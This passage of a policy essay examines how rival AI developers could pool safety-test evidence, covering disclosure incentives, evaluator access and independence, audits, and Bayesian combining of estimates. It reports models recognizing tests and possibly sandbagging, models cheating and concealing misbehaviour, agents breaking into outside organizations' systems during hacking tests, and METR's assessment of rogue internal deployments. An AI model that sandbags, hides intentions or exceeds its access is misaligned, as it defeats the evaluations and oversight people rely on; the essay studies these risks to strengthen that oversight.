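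*Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) drops that assumption. Its example is a homeowner who suspects there is water under her house. If she hires a surveyor, she must tell buyers the result, and they will pay less if there is water. If she doesn't hire one, buyers can't distinguish her from owners who had no reason to look. So the owners with the worst houses avoid the survey, even when its results would let someone repair the damage. Before they run a serious test, a developer's staff may similarly suspect that their model is good at hacking.

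Mandatory disclosure can even make ignorance more believable. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that a seller tests and discloses when disclosure is voluntary, because buyers are suspicious of silence. When sellers must disclose whatever they know, buyers can take silence to mean that the seller didn't test, so the seller may choose not to.

Suppose a release is worth 10 to a developer, and a dangerous model would cause damage of 40, of which the developer would bear 5. The group allows a release if the chance that the model is dangerous is below 25%, where the expected damage equals the benefit. Everyone thinks the chance is 15%. If the developer doesn't test, the group allows the release, and the developer expects to gain 10 − 0.15 × 5 = 9.25. If it runs a perfect test and must share the result, the group blocks the release 15% of the time, and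 the developer expects to gain 0.85 × 10 = 8.5. It therefore prefers not to test, even if the test is free. The expected value for everyone together is 8.5 with the test and only 10 − 0.15 × 40 = 4 without it.

In the example, the developer would choose to test if it had to pay for all the damage, since it would expect only 4 without a test. This is a simple case of a result in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2006). Companies learn more about their products' risks when they may keep quiet about them than when they must disclose them, but this difference disappears under strict liability, where a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Liability is a weaker incentive for AI catastrophes, because the damage could be far more than a company can pay.

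An AI developer is more likely to stop testing early than to skip a test completely. More elicitation can raise a model's best score but can't lower it, so a developer whose model scores just below the threshold has a reason to stop. Developers also have good reasons to continue, since they want to find dangers before their customers do and much of the same work improves their products.

### Minimum effort, safety margins and missing tests

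Under the rule from the shared list of evidence, the group assumes the worst about any item marked "not tested", so a developer no longer gains by not testing. In the example, the group would block the untested release, making it worth nothing to the developer, so the developer would run the test, which has an expected value of 8.5. *Shifting the burden of proof* argues more broadly that developers should have to show that their models are safe, instead of leaving testers to find the danger.

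A developer could run a weak test and report that the model passed. The group therefore has to set a minimum effort and treat any test below it as if it had not been run. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) gives some theoretical support for a demanding standard. In its model, sellers who choose their own tests tend to pick simple pass/fail ones, and raising the certification standard can give buyers better information while reducing spending on tests.

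Deciding what the minimum should be is harder. Some companies already promise to match the effort of likely attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one of them 75% for this, but noted that the company could have given more detail about the resources it assumed attackers would have. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, includes elicitation experiments in its guidance for outside testers.

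A fixed budget goes out of date quickly. A minimum of 2.5 million tokens would have found only 2 of the 14 hours in UK AISI's hacking tests. UK AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it plans to set by checking whether a larger budget still lets the model solve harder tasks. A group could similarly require developers to keep doubling the budget until a doubling adds less than, say, two percentage points. The rule would need a ceiling, such as the most a plausible attacker would spend, because tasks that take a person a week can take an AI agent billions of tokens.

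A safety margin is an amount the group adds to a score to account for whatever the developer failed to elicit. In the example where the model succeeds 17.5% of the time with 10 million tokens, the group might assume that attackers can use 50 million, so it would add 12.5 points and treat the score as 30%. A developer that suspects the margin is too large can test at 50 million tokens and replace the assumption with a measurement, which gives developers a reason to test more thoroughly.

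The margin is reliable only if the forecast behind it is accurate, and UK AISI lists as an open question whether low-budget runs can predict performance at high budgets. A margin based on older models will also tend to be too small, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. The curve doesn't include gains from better tools or further training. This matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights, since attackers can then keep improving the model for years. For such a release, the group should probably require the developer to try further training itself rather than rely on a margin.

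Another option is a rule, considered by Bar-Gill and Porat, that requires sellers to disclose what they know, but only after the sale. This gives sellers more reason to investigate than mandatory disclosure before the sale, but less than voluntary disclosure. It might suit a model that stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can still restrict or withdraw it. If the weights are published, disclosure would come too late for that.

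### Models that recognize a test

Even a determined effort can miss capabilities if a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers results up to 2025, found that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but found no evidence yet of models trying to do so on their own.

Newer evidence is harder to interpret. OpenAI describes a test by Apollo Research in which GPT-5.5 understood that high scores might lead the company to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still scored 99.6% to 100%. But in 52% of these samples, its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends, compared with 0% in the comparison runs. The high scores are reassuring, but the model may have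 answered honestly because it suspected such a test.

Evaluators can search a model's reasoning for suspicions that it is being tested, but a model may not write them down. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's warning that this model can often distinguish tests from real use "even when this awareness is not verbalized". Finding few written suspicions is therefore weak evidence that a model didn't notice the test.

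Evaluators now add other evidence and qualify their conclusions. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that strategic underperformance was unlikely. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. Competitors should treat such answers as the developer's word unless someone can check them against internal records.

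In its guidance, OpenAI asks testers to report how they looked for sandbagging and awareness of being tested, and how any confirmed cases affected the result. Competitors could also ask a developer whether it had trained the model's reasoning to look acceptable, because that could teach the model to hide its intentions. METR gave OpenAI credit for avoiding such training with GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR also took some comfort from the model's visible faults, such as cheating and concealing misbehavior, because OpenAI had detected and reported them. METR said it might become more worried if future models misbehave much less, since they may have learned to avoid detection. It added that a conventional test before release can't settle this question without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

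## Giving outsiders access to repeat the assessment

A competitor who reads the records of a test can only guess what other tests would have found. Outsiders with access to the model can run those tests and do their own elicitation.

Suppose an attacker might target 200 kinds of network, and the model is good at breaking into ten of them. A developer that suspects which ten can test the model on 40 of the others and share a complete, honest record of the model failing. If an outsider picks 20 of the 200 kinds at random, the chance of including at least one of the ten is about 66%. With 40 it is about 90%. The outsider's 20 tests are better evidence for the group than the developer's 40 because the developer did not choose them. They lose this advantage if the developer sees the list early enough to train the model on it.

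Preparing to share records with an outsider can also lead a developer to search its own records more thoroughly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it came across a set that the scan had missed, which contained the fourth case. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by a first pass, and found no other cases as serious. Anthropic did all of this searching itself.

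### From reading a report to working inside the company

At the lowest level of access, outsiders read the developer's report and perhaps ask questions about it. They can show when a conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence, but they depend on the developer for the evidence.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to the model into three types. With black-box access, outsiders can send requests to the model and read its outputs. The developer can also give them a version without refusals and switch off the classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. Testing the released product is a poor substitute because its safeguards can hide what the model can do, limits on the number of requests can make the samples too small, and the release has already happened.

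Some developers also let evaluators see the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. This helps evaluators tell whether a model that didn't complete a task lacked the ability, refused, or failed on purpose.

Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's internal workings, such as its log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigns to each possible next piece of text. If a model agrees to a dangerous request once in 10,000 tries, an outsider who can only collect answers needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it agree at least once. With log-probabilities, the outsider may be able to estimate the chance of that answer without ever seeing it.

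With white-box access, outsiders can see everything inside the model and train it further. Attackers could do the same with published weights, so a group deciding whether to publish a model's weights would want outsiders to have tried further training first.

Charnock and colleagues define access levels that combine these types with the amount of information the developer provides. Access Level 1 is black-box access with minimal information, which may be enough for a minor update. Level 2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for a model with significantly greater abilities than the previous one. Level 3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, which might suit a model that is a step change in ability, or a deployment decision that depends on the evaluation, such as a release that several developers judge together.

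Time also limits what outsiders can find. Charnock and colleagues describe arrangements ranging from no access before release to more than 20 business days, and note that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even with deep access, outsiders who have five days will probably miss an ability that took a developer's engineers two months to elicit.

The main objections to deeper access are that evaluators could leak secrets or misuse an unprotected model, and that supervising them takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these problems with safeguards from other industries. They add that companies often volunteer for outside assessments, so the benefits might outweigh the drawbacks. This is weak support for deep access, since those assessments mostly involve shallow access. The objection about secrets is much weaker when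 the developer plans to publish the weights, because everyone will soon have the same access as the evaluator, but it still applies if the group blocks the release.

At the deepest level of access, outsiders work inside the company. They can interview staff, read internal discussions and see how the company uses models it hasn't released. This lets them check statements about the company as well as about the model.

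| What outsiders can do | A false claim they could expose | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Read the developer's report | "The evidence shows that the risk is low", when it doesn't | Any evidence that the developer left out |
| Query the model | "The model can't break into hospital networks", when ordinary prompting is enough | Abilities hidden behind refusals |
| Query a version without refusals and read its reasoning | "It failed because it isn't able to", when it refused or held back | Motives that the model doesn't write down |
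| See log-probabilities and other internal data | "It never agrees to such requests", when it does so rarely | Abilities that appear only after more training |
| Train the model further | "The ability isn't there", when a week of training brings it out | Abilities that need more training than the outsiders can afford |
| Work inside the company | "These are all the tests we ran" or "We monitor every internal agent" | Records that the developer destroyed or never made |

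Outsiders can catch a false claim only if it is specific enough to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that it is too early to talk about "verifying" and "auditing", because companies don't make standardized claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. Nobody has settled how to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, either. Her point applies more to that risk than to hacking, where a claim such as "fewer than 20% of attempts succeed" can be checked.

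### Four levels of assurance

Even an outsider with enough access to train a model further may know very little if the developer has handed over the wrong model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how much a reader can rely on an audit's conclusions.

AAL-1 is the highest level of auditing in current practice. Auditors at this level can mainly draw conclusions about one system, and they rely heavily on information from the company. They could catch a false statement about how often a model breaks into practice networks, but they probably couldn't tell if the developer gave them a weaker model than the one its own staff use.

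At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company. If a developer claimed that its safety team had approved a release when the team had objected, auditors with access to meeting records and staff could find out.

At AAL-3, auditors would accept still fewer of the company's assumptions. For example, they might trace the evaluated model back through the training records instead of accepting its label. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out "materially significant deception", such as a second, more dangerous model that the company had hidden from them.

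Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all developers of the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organizationally feasible. So competitors who exchange audits today can largely protect themselves against mistakes, overstatement and careless tests, but much less against a rival determined to deceive them.

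An audit also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. A group that allowed a release in March based on an audit would need to know whether the developer had trained the model again in April.

### METR's pilot at four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report describes the most ambitious outside assessment of several competing developers so far. Between February 16 and March 16, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was.

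METR assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", a set of AI agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It tested public models and models the companies had shared. It also drew on a separate exercise at Anthropic in which testers inside the company probed its defenses. METR organized the evidence under three headings: means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the attempts would get past the safeguards).

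METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which parts of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve it. They received a draft a week before publication, and in response METR made only minor changes to correct or add information.

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against the companies' countermeasures. It expected this robustness to increase substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

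METR was frank about the weaknesses of the arrangement, which it said was "not designed to provide robust accountability":

- Any company could leave without public notice, at any time before it approved the use of its non-public information.
- Companies could redact or anonymize non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned this only when it judged the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details disappeared without a note.
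- METR depends on good relations with the companies, which affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.
- METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

The option to leave silently recreates the problem in Dye's model, where nobody can tell whether a silent sender has bad news or no news. Readers know that four companies finished the pilot, but not whether a fifth started it and left when the findings looked bad. METR could have prevented this by publishing the list of participants on the first day, although fewer companies might then have joined.

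The lack of comparisons matters more to the companies than to the public. Suppose three of them monitored their internal agents well and the fourth did very little monitoring. The public report might describe the industry correctly without showing the other three that they should be worried about the fourth. Companies that want to make a decision together could fix this by exchanging their private reports. The pilot already produced those reports with the same evaluator, at the same time and on the same questions, so they are far easier to compare than four separate company reports.

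METR stood by its conclusions despite these limits. It also noted that, under earlier arrangements, it had to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for approval.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Later engagements between METR and Anthropic had quite different terms. In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). That section of the August report covers the danger that Anthropic's models might act against its wishes in such settings. The reviewers called their work "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and its comments didn't change METR's conclusions. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed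 that the risk was low.

With this kind of access, reviewers can criticize an argument but can't tell whether the facts in it are complete. The veto also means that readers see only the reviews a company has allowed. If Anthropic had blocked a harsher review, the public might never have learned that it existed. The lack of redactions in the published review is still reassuring, but only about that review.

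Five days before that review came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". Six METR staff now have company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic has also encouraged its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with alignment colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

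METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing:

- In the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report.
- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still redact information, but the evaluators can challenge the redactions publicly.
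- In the third, they have employee-like access and similar publication rights.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings in the third tier and can require only narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

| METR's work | What METR could see | What the companies could do to the published text |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot at four companies, February to March | The most capable internal models with their reasoning, and non-public information | Redact non-public information or leave silently, but not approve the report |
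| Review of the misalignment section, October | Anthropic's internal Risk Report only | Veto it or redact any part |
| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed, November | Extensive non-public data and interviews with researchers | Redact non-public information |
| Embedded team at Anthropic, from October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Require narrow redactions, which METR can question |

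The November assessment, which Anthropic heavily redacted, began long before the embedded arrangement and is separate from it, according to Sam McCandlish's post reproduced by ETV Bharat. The embedded team's first report will therefore be a better test of the new terms. METR has promised to "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations" of the work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

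Excluding the architecture probably makes it only slightly harder for METR to judge what a model can do, because METR can test the model directly. The exclusion could matter more for METR's estimates of how fast the next model will improve. Excluding customer data is easier to defend on privacy grounds, but it makes misuse by customers harder to investigate.

Competitors might also object to the basic design, because six people in one company learn a great deal about that company, but a joint decision needs comparable findings about all of them. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, one measure under discussion would prevent evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, so that they can't carry secrets to a rival. An evaluation organization could still produce comparable findings by placing separate teams in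 several companies, as long as the teams use the same tests and report in the same format. But if the rule applied to whole organizations, each developer would need a different one, and some of the differences in the findings would come from the evaluators rather than the developers.

### OpenAI's position

OpenAI has also promised to let evaluators work inside the company and to give them "editorial independence". It has told Reuters that it isn't seeking the right to approve the full text of their reports. As standard practice, it redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have had disputes with evaluators over how much the evaluators may publish.

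The most detailed public account of outsiders working at OpenAI concerns an incident in July 2026. During a hacking test, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research investigated and had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but The Indian Express reports that the work took six days over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data.

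The gaps may have been accidental. Anthropic's own scan also missed transcripts, and nobody has shown that OpenAI held anything back. But investigators who left after the planned two days would have written their report from an incomplete record, so outsiders should be able to return. The two nonprofits praised the access that OpenAI ultimately gave them and stood by their findings. After OpenAI commented on the report, they edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed.

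Outside evaluators working inside a company also depend on its employees, who know which files exist and which decisions were controversial. OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers in October, according to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Although he is a harsh critic of the company's culture, he described OpenAI as "feeling forced" to do so. In the same week, David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's major launches, resigned and publicly criticized its lack of care. Neither event shows that OpenAI punishes people for talking to evaluators, but staff who feel insecure may still say less in an interview. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, which would help, and the evaluators' open letter of September asks for protection from retaliation.

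### When competitors test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own alignment tests on the other's public models, and they published the results in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They accessed the models through APIs, and both companies relaxed some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

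Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as or better than the Claude models in most of its tests, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more likely to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of questions in a test of factual accuracy, while o3 and o4-mini refused far fewer but gave more wrong answers. The Claude models were also somewhat easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini.

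Both companies published findings that reflected badly on themselves as well as on their competitor. This is some evidence that rivals can test each other in good faith, although the stakes were low. The models were already public, so no finding could have delayed a launch. The tests also examined how the models tend to behave, not whether they had dangerous abilities such as hacking or helping with biological weapons. Anthropic warned that it knew its own models better than OpenAI's, which could have made the comparison unfair.

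In theory, a rival is a useful evaluator because it has the skills, the computing power and a reason to look hard for problems. With access to the model, it could also gather its own evidence. But it has reasons to exaggerate what it finds and to study the model for ideas. Developers could instead let rivals propose tests and have an independent evaluator run them. A developer would then face tests written by the people most eager to find a problem, without giving them its model. If the developer disputes a result, the evaluator can rerun the test in front of both sides.

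### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own evaluators. Even if every report is honest, a company can pick an organization it expects to be lenient, or give the deepest access to one whose methods are unlikely to reveal the company's weaknesses.

Payment creates a second problem. In its announcement, Anthropic requires evaluators to be independent and says they shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. But its first embedded evaluator was Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The evaluators' open letter argues that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies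 they assess. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with nonprofits, which would use their own funding.

Unpaid evaluators are not fully independent either. METR assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 without payment, under an agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary while METR approved the final text. METR still needs access, which a company can refuse to renew. METR and Redwood have said that how they drafted and edited the Hugging Face report reflected a worry about deterring developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents. That concern is reasonable, but it could affect a report as much as a fee could.

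The best evidence on how much these arrangements matter comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers changed several things:

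- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Engineers also repeated measurements at plants under the usual system to check the auditors' reports. Those auditors reported that 7% of the plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but the true share was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they expected the regulator to receive accurate reports.

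The experiment changed the assignment, the payment and the checks together, so it can't show precisely how much each contributed. Measuring smoke is also much easier than measuring what an AI model can do. An engineer who returns to a chimney can show that the auditor's figure was wrong, but two competent evaluators may get different results from the same model because they elicited its abilities differently. This would make it harder for a group of AI developers to tell a corrupt evaluator from an unlucky one. It would also make paying evaluators for accuracy risky, since that could push them toward whatever result they expect the second team to get.

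The other changes would carry over more easily. Competing developers could pay into a common fund and let a third party assign evaluators at random from an approved list. With only a handful of qualified organizations, the assignments would be fairly predictable, but developers could no longer choose a favorite. A second team could repeat a sample of the tests. Suppose it repeats one assessment in five and detects half of the deliberately lenient ones it repeats. An evaluator then has a 10% chance of exposure for each lenient assessment, so if leniency would bring it $1 million in future business, exposure has to cost it more than $10 million to deter it. A fine of that size might bankrupt a nonprofit, but the threat of losing its place on the approved list could deter it about as well.

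Brundage and colleagues recommend requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships and requiring staff to wait before moving between companies and auditors. They also recommend standard contracts that would make it harder for companies to shop for a favorable auditor. Finally, they want an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It would be modeled on the body that supervises the auditors of US public companies.

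### What the law requires

Most access is still voluntary. The White House accord doesn't specify how evaluators should work, and nobody can enforce it in court.

The European Union goes further. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories agree to use qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions, for example when the model is similarly safe to one that has already passed an assessment, or when the developer has searched early and found nobody suitable. They must give evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The Act also allows the European Commission to evaluate a model itself and request access to it, including its source code.

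The Code doesn't precisely define "appropriate". It refers to "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes, which Charnock and colleagues match to their three access levels. On their reading, a developer that offers only black-box access and minimal information could still be following best practice. They acknowledge that the standards may change, and their interpretation does not bind the European authorities. If regulators accepted the lowest level for every model, the Code would guarantee outside evaluators little more than they could get from the public product, apart from earlier access and a version without refusals.

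US states have acted before the federal government. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish the extent to which they used outside evaluators when assessing a new model for catastrophic risks. It doesn't require them to use any, because legislators dropped an audit requirement before passing the bill. Illinois's SB 315 and a 2026 California law on auditors have since addressed outside audits.

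A legal duty to be audited can keep a developer from quietly dropping out, because a missing audit would be a violation. It would also stop developers from gaining an advantage by refusing an assessment that their rivals had accepted. But the audits in Gujarat were already compulsory, and the plants still got the reports they wanted until someone else chose and paid the auditors.

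## Turning pooled evidence into one joint estimate

After developers exchange test records, proof of effort and access to their models, someone has to combine the evidence into one estimate that the group can compare with its threshold.

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, have about equally capable models and must decide together whether to publish the weights. They call the models dangerous if criminals could use the weights to shut down hospital networks. Before testing, each developer estimates a 10% chance that the models are dangerous, and all three have agreed to publish only if their joint estimate ends up below 15%.

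Each then tests its own model. A result's likelihood ratio determines how much it should change the estimate. This ratio is the probability of the result if the models are dangerous divided by its probability if they are not. Suppose a dangerous model would break into at least six of A's forty practice networks 60% of the time, and a harmless one 20% of the time. A's model breaks into seven, so A's result has a ratio of 3. B's result is mildly worrying, with a ratio of 2, and C's is reassuring, with a ratio of 0.5.

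### Averaging estimates or combining evidence

By Bayes' rule, each developer multiplies its starting odds by its ratio. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. A's result raises them to 3 to 9, or 25%. B ends at 2 to 9, or 18.2%, and C at 0.5 to 9, or 5.3%. If they send each other only these estimates and take the average, they get about 16%. If they share the results, they can multiply all three ratios (3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3), which makes the joint odds 3 to 9, or 25%.

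The average reflects what a typical developer believes after seeing one result, but the group wants to know what someone should believe after seeing all three. The gap between the average and the combined estimate is wider when the results agree. If all three ratios were 2, each developer would report 18.2%, so the average would also be 18.2%, while the combined evidence would give 47%.

Statisticians call a formula for merging several people's probabilities an opinion pool. According to *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013), the two most common are the linear pool, which is a weighted average, and the logarithmic pool, which uses a weighted geometric mean. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) describes how the geometric means are then rescaled so the probabilities add up to one. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool gives the three developers 13.8%. So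 one standard formula blocks the release and the other allows it, even though everyone reported honestly.

*A Bayesian approach to compatibility, improvement, and pooling of quantum states* (2011) describes a pooling rule for people who start from the same prior and collect different data, a case neither formula is designed for. The rule multiplies the probabilities and corrects for the shared prior. Applied to the three estimates, it recovers the 25% exactly, so the group could in principle get the right answer without seeing any evidence. But the group would have to trust that all three reported honestly, started from the same prior and ran separate tests, because nobody can check any of that from three percentages.

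### How A can still influence the result

If A wants to publish and the group averages estimates, A only has to report its 25% estimate as 21% to bring the average below 15%. If A reports 10%, the average falls to about 11%.

If the group has A's test record, A can't do this, because everyone can count the seven break-ins. But A can still withhold the record or run a weaker test. Suppose less elicitation would have produced a ratio of only 1.5.

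| What A does | Group averages estimates | Group combines evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 16%: stop | 25%: stop |
| Shades its estimate to 10% | 11%: go ahead | Not possible |
| Stays silent, and the group ignores the silence | 12%: go ahead | 10%: go ahead |
| Tests weakly and reports honestly | 13%: go ahead | 14.3%: go ahead |

The group can counter silence by treating it as bad news. Weak testing is harder to counter because 14.3% is the correct estimate given the weak evidence. A benefits from weak testing because the group's estimate started below its threshold, so A does better if the others learn little. If the prior were 20%, B's and C's results would cancel out and leave the estimate at 20%. A would then need a result with a likelihood ratio below about 0.7 to get approval, so it would have a reason to test thoroughly if it expected good news.

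### Double counting

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each result adds new evidence. Suppose B ran no test of its own and got its figure by reanalyzing A's transcripts. The group would then have only two results, A's and C's, with a combined ratio of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 instead of 3. The joint estimate would be 14.3%, so the release would go ahead. If the group counted B's figure as separate evidence, it would block a release that its own rule allows.

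Most real cases fall between these two extremes. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates the problem with a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Two experts each see one flip land heads, and each puts the chance of heads tomorrow at 2/3. The right joint estimate is 2/3, the average, if they saw the same flip, but *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) calculates that it is 3/4 if they saw different flips.

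Treating the two flips as independent evidence about tomorrow would give 80%, which is too high. The flips are separate, but the same bias affects both, so the second has a ratio of 1.5 instead of 2 once the first is known. Similarly, if AI tests A and B both used "capture the flag" puzzles, and models are better at puzzles than at real attacks, both tests overstate the danger for the same reason. If B's ratio falls to 1.5 once A's result is known, the joint estimate is 20%.

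Forecasting researchers have studied how far to adjust an average of estimates to allow for this. They call moving it toward 0 or 1 "extremizing". *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) assumes that forecasters differ because each has only part of the information. Weighted averages are underconfident when forecasters use very different information, according to *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015). Teams of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, already share what they know, and *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) found that averages of their forecasts often need little or no adjustment. In one example in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017), the right adjustment shrinks when one piece of private information becomes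 shared.

Competing developers' evidence probably overlaps in part, since they run private tests but also read the same public research. A group that has only their estimates would have to guess the overlap, but with the evaluation records it can compare the task lists, software and dates.

Safeguards can create the same error in the other direction. If one safeguard fails against 10% of attacks and a second against 20%, both could fail against as many as 10%, because the same jailbreak may defeat both. Multiplying the two rates gives 2%, which assumes that the failures are independent. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* concerns opinions rather than failures of this kind. For these failures, *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, uses the whole possible range, here 0% to 10%, unless someone has demonstrated that the safeguards are independent.

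The group also has to be sure that all the results concern the same question. The example assumes that the three models are either all dangerous or all harmless. If one model could be dangerous while the others were harmless, and C's result were not evidence about A's model, multiplying the ratios would be a mistake. The chance that at least one model is dangerous would then be between 25%, the highest single estimate, and about 48%, the sum of all three.

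### What stays a matter of judgment

The joint estimate also depends on the group's prior, which Bayes' rule does not supply. With a combined ratio of 3, a prior of 5% leads to 13.6% and a release, while a prior of 20% leads to 43%. Experts can differ by much more than that. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) cites a survey of 1,321 AI researchers in which the middle 90% of estimates of existential risk from AI ran from 0% to 70%, with a median of 5%. Existential risk is a much broader question than the one about hospital networks, but the group still has no reason to expect easy agreement on a prior.

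Each developer can write down its prior before anyone sees results, so that it can't adjust the prior afterwards to cancel out bad news. This is better than asking AI models for a neutral prior. The middle 90% of models in the same paper gave estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%, but models that learned from similar text may agree without being right. Developers can also agree on the combined ratio without agreeing on the prior, and each can then apply the ratio to its own prior.

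The threat model determines which results matter. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. One premise was that scheming would require the stealth of the most skilled humans. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) disputes this by citing two accidents that involved no stealth. In 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software deployment cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes. If the reviewers are right, a test showing that a model is bad at hiding is less reassuring, even though the test result is the same.

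The likelihood ratios are judgments too. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an exact formula for simple tests. If a dangerous model responds harmfully to a share p of prompts and an acceptable model to a share s, a clean result on n prompts has a likelihood ratio of [(1 − p)/(1 − s)]ⁿ. With 520 prompts, p = 0.1% and s = 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, which would lower a 10% estimate that the model is dangerous only to 7.9%. With p = 1% and s = 0.5%, the same clean result would lower it to about 0.8%.

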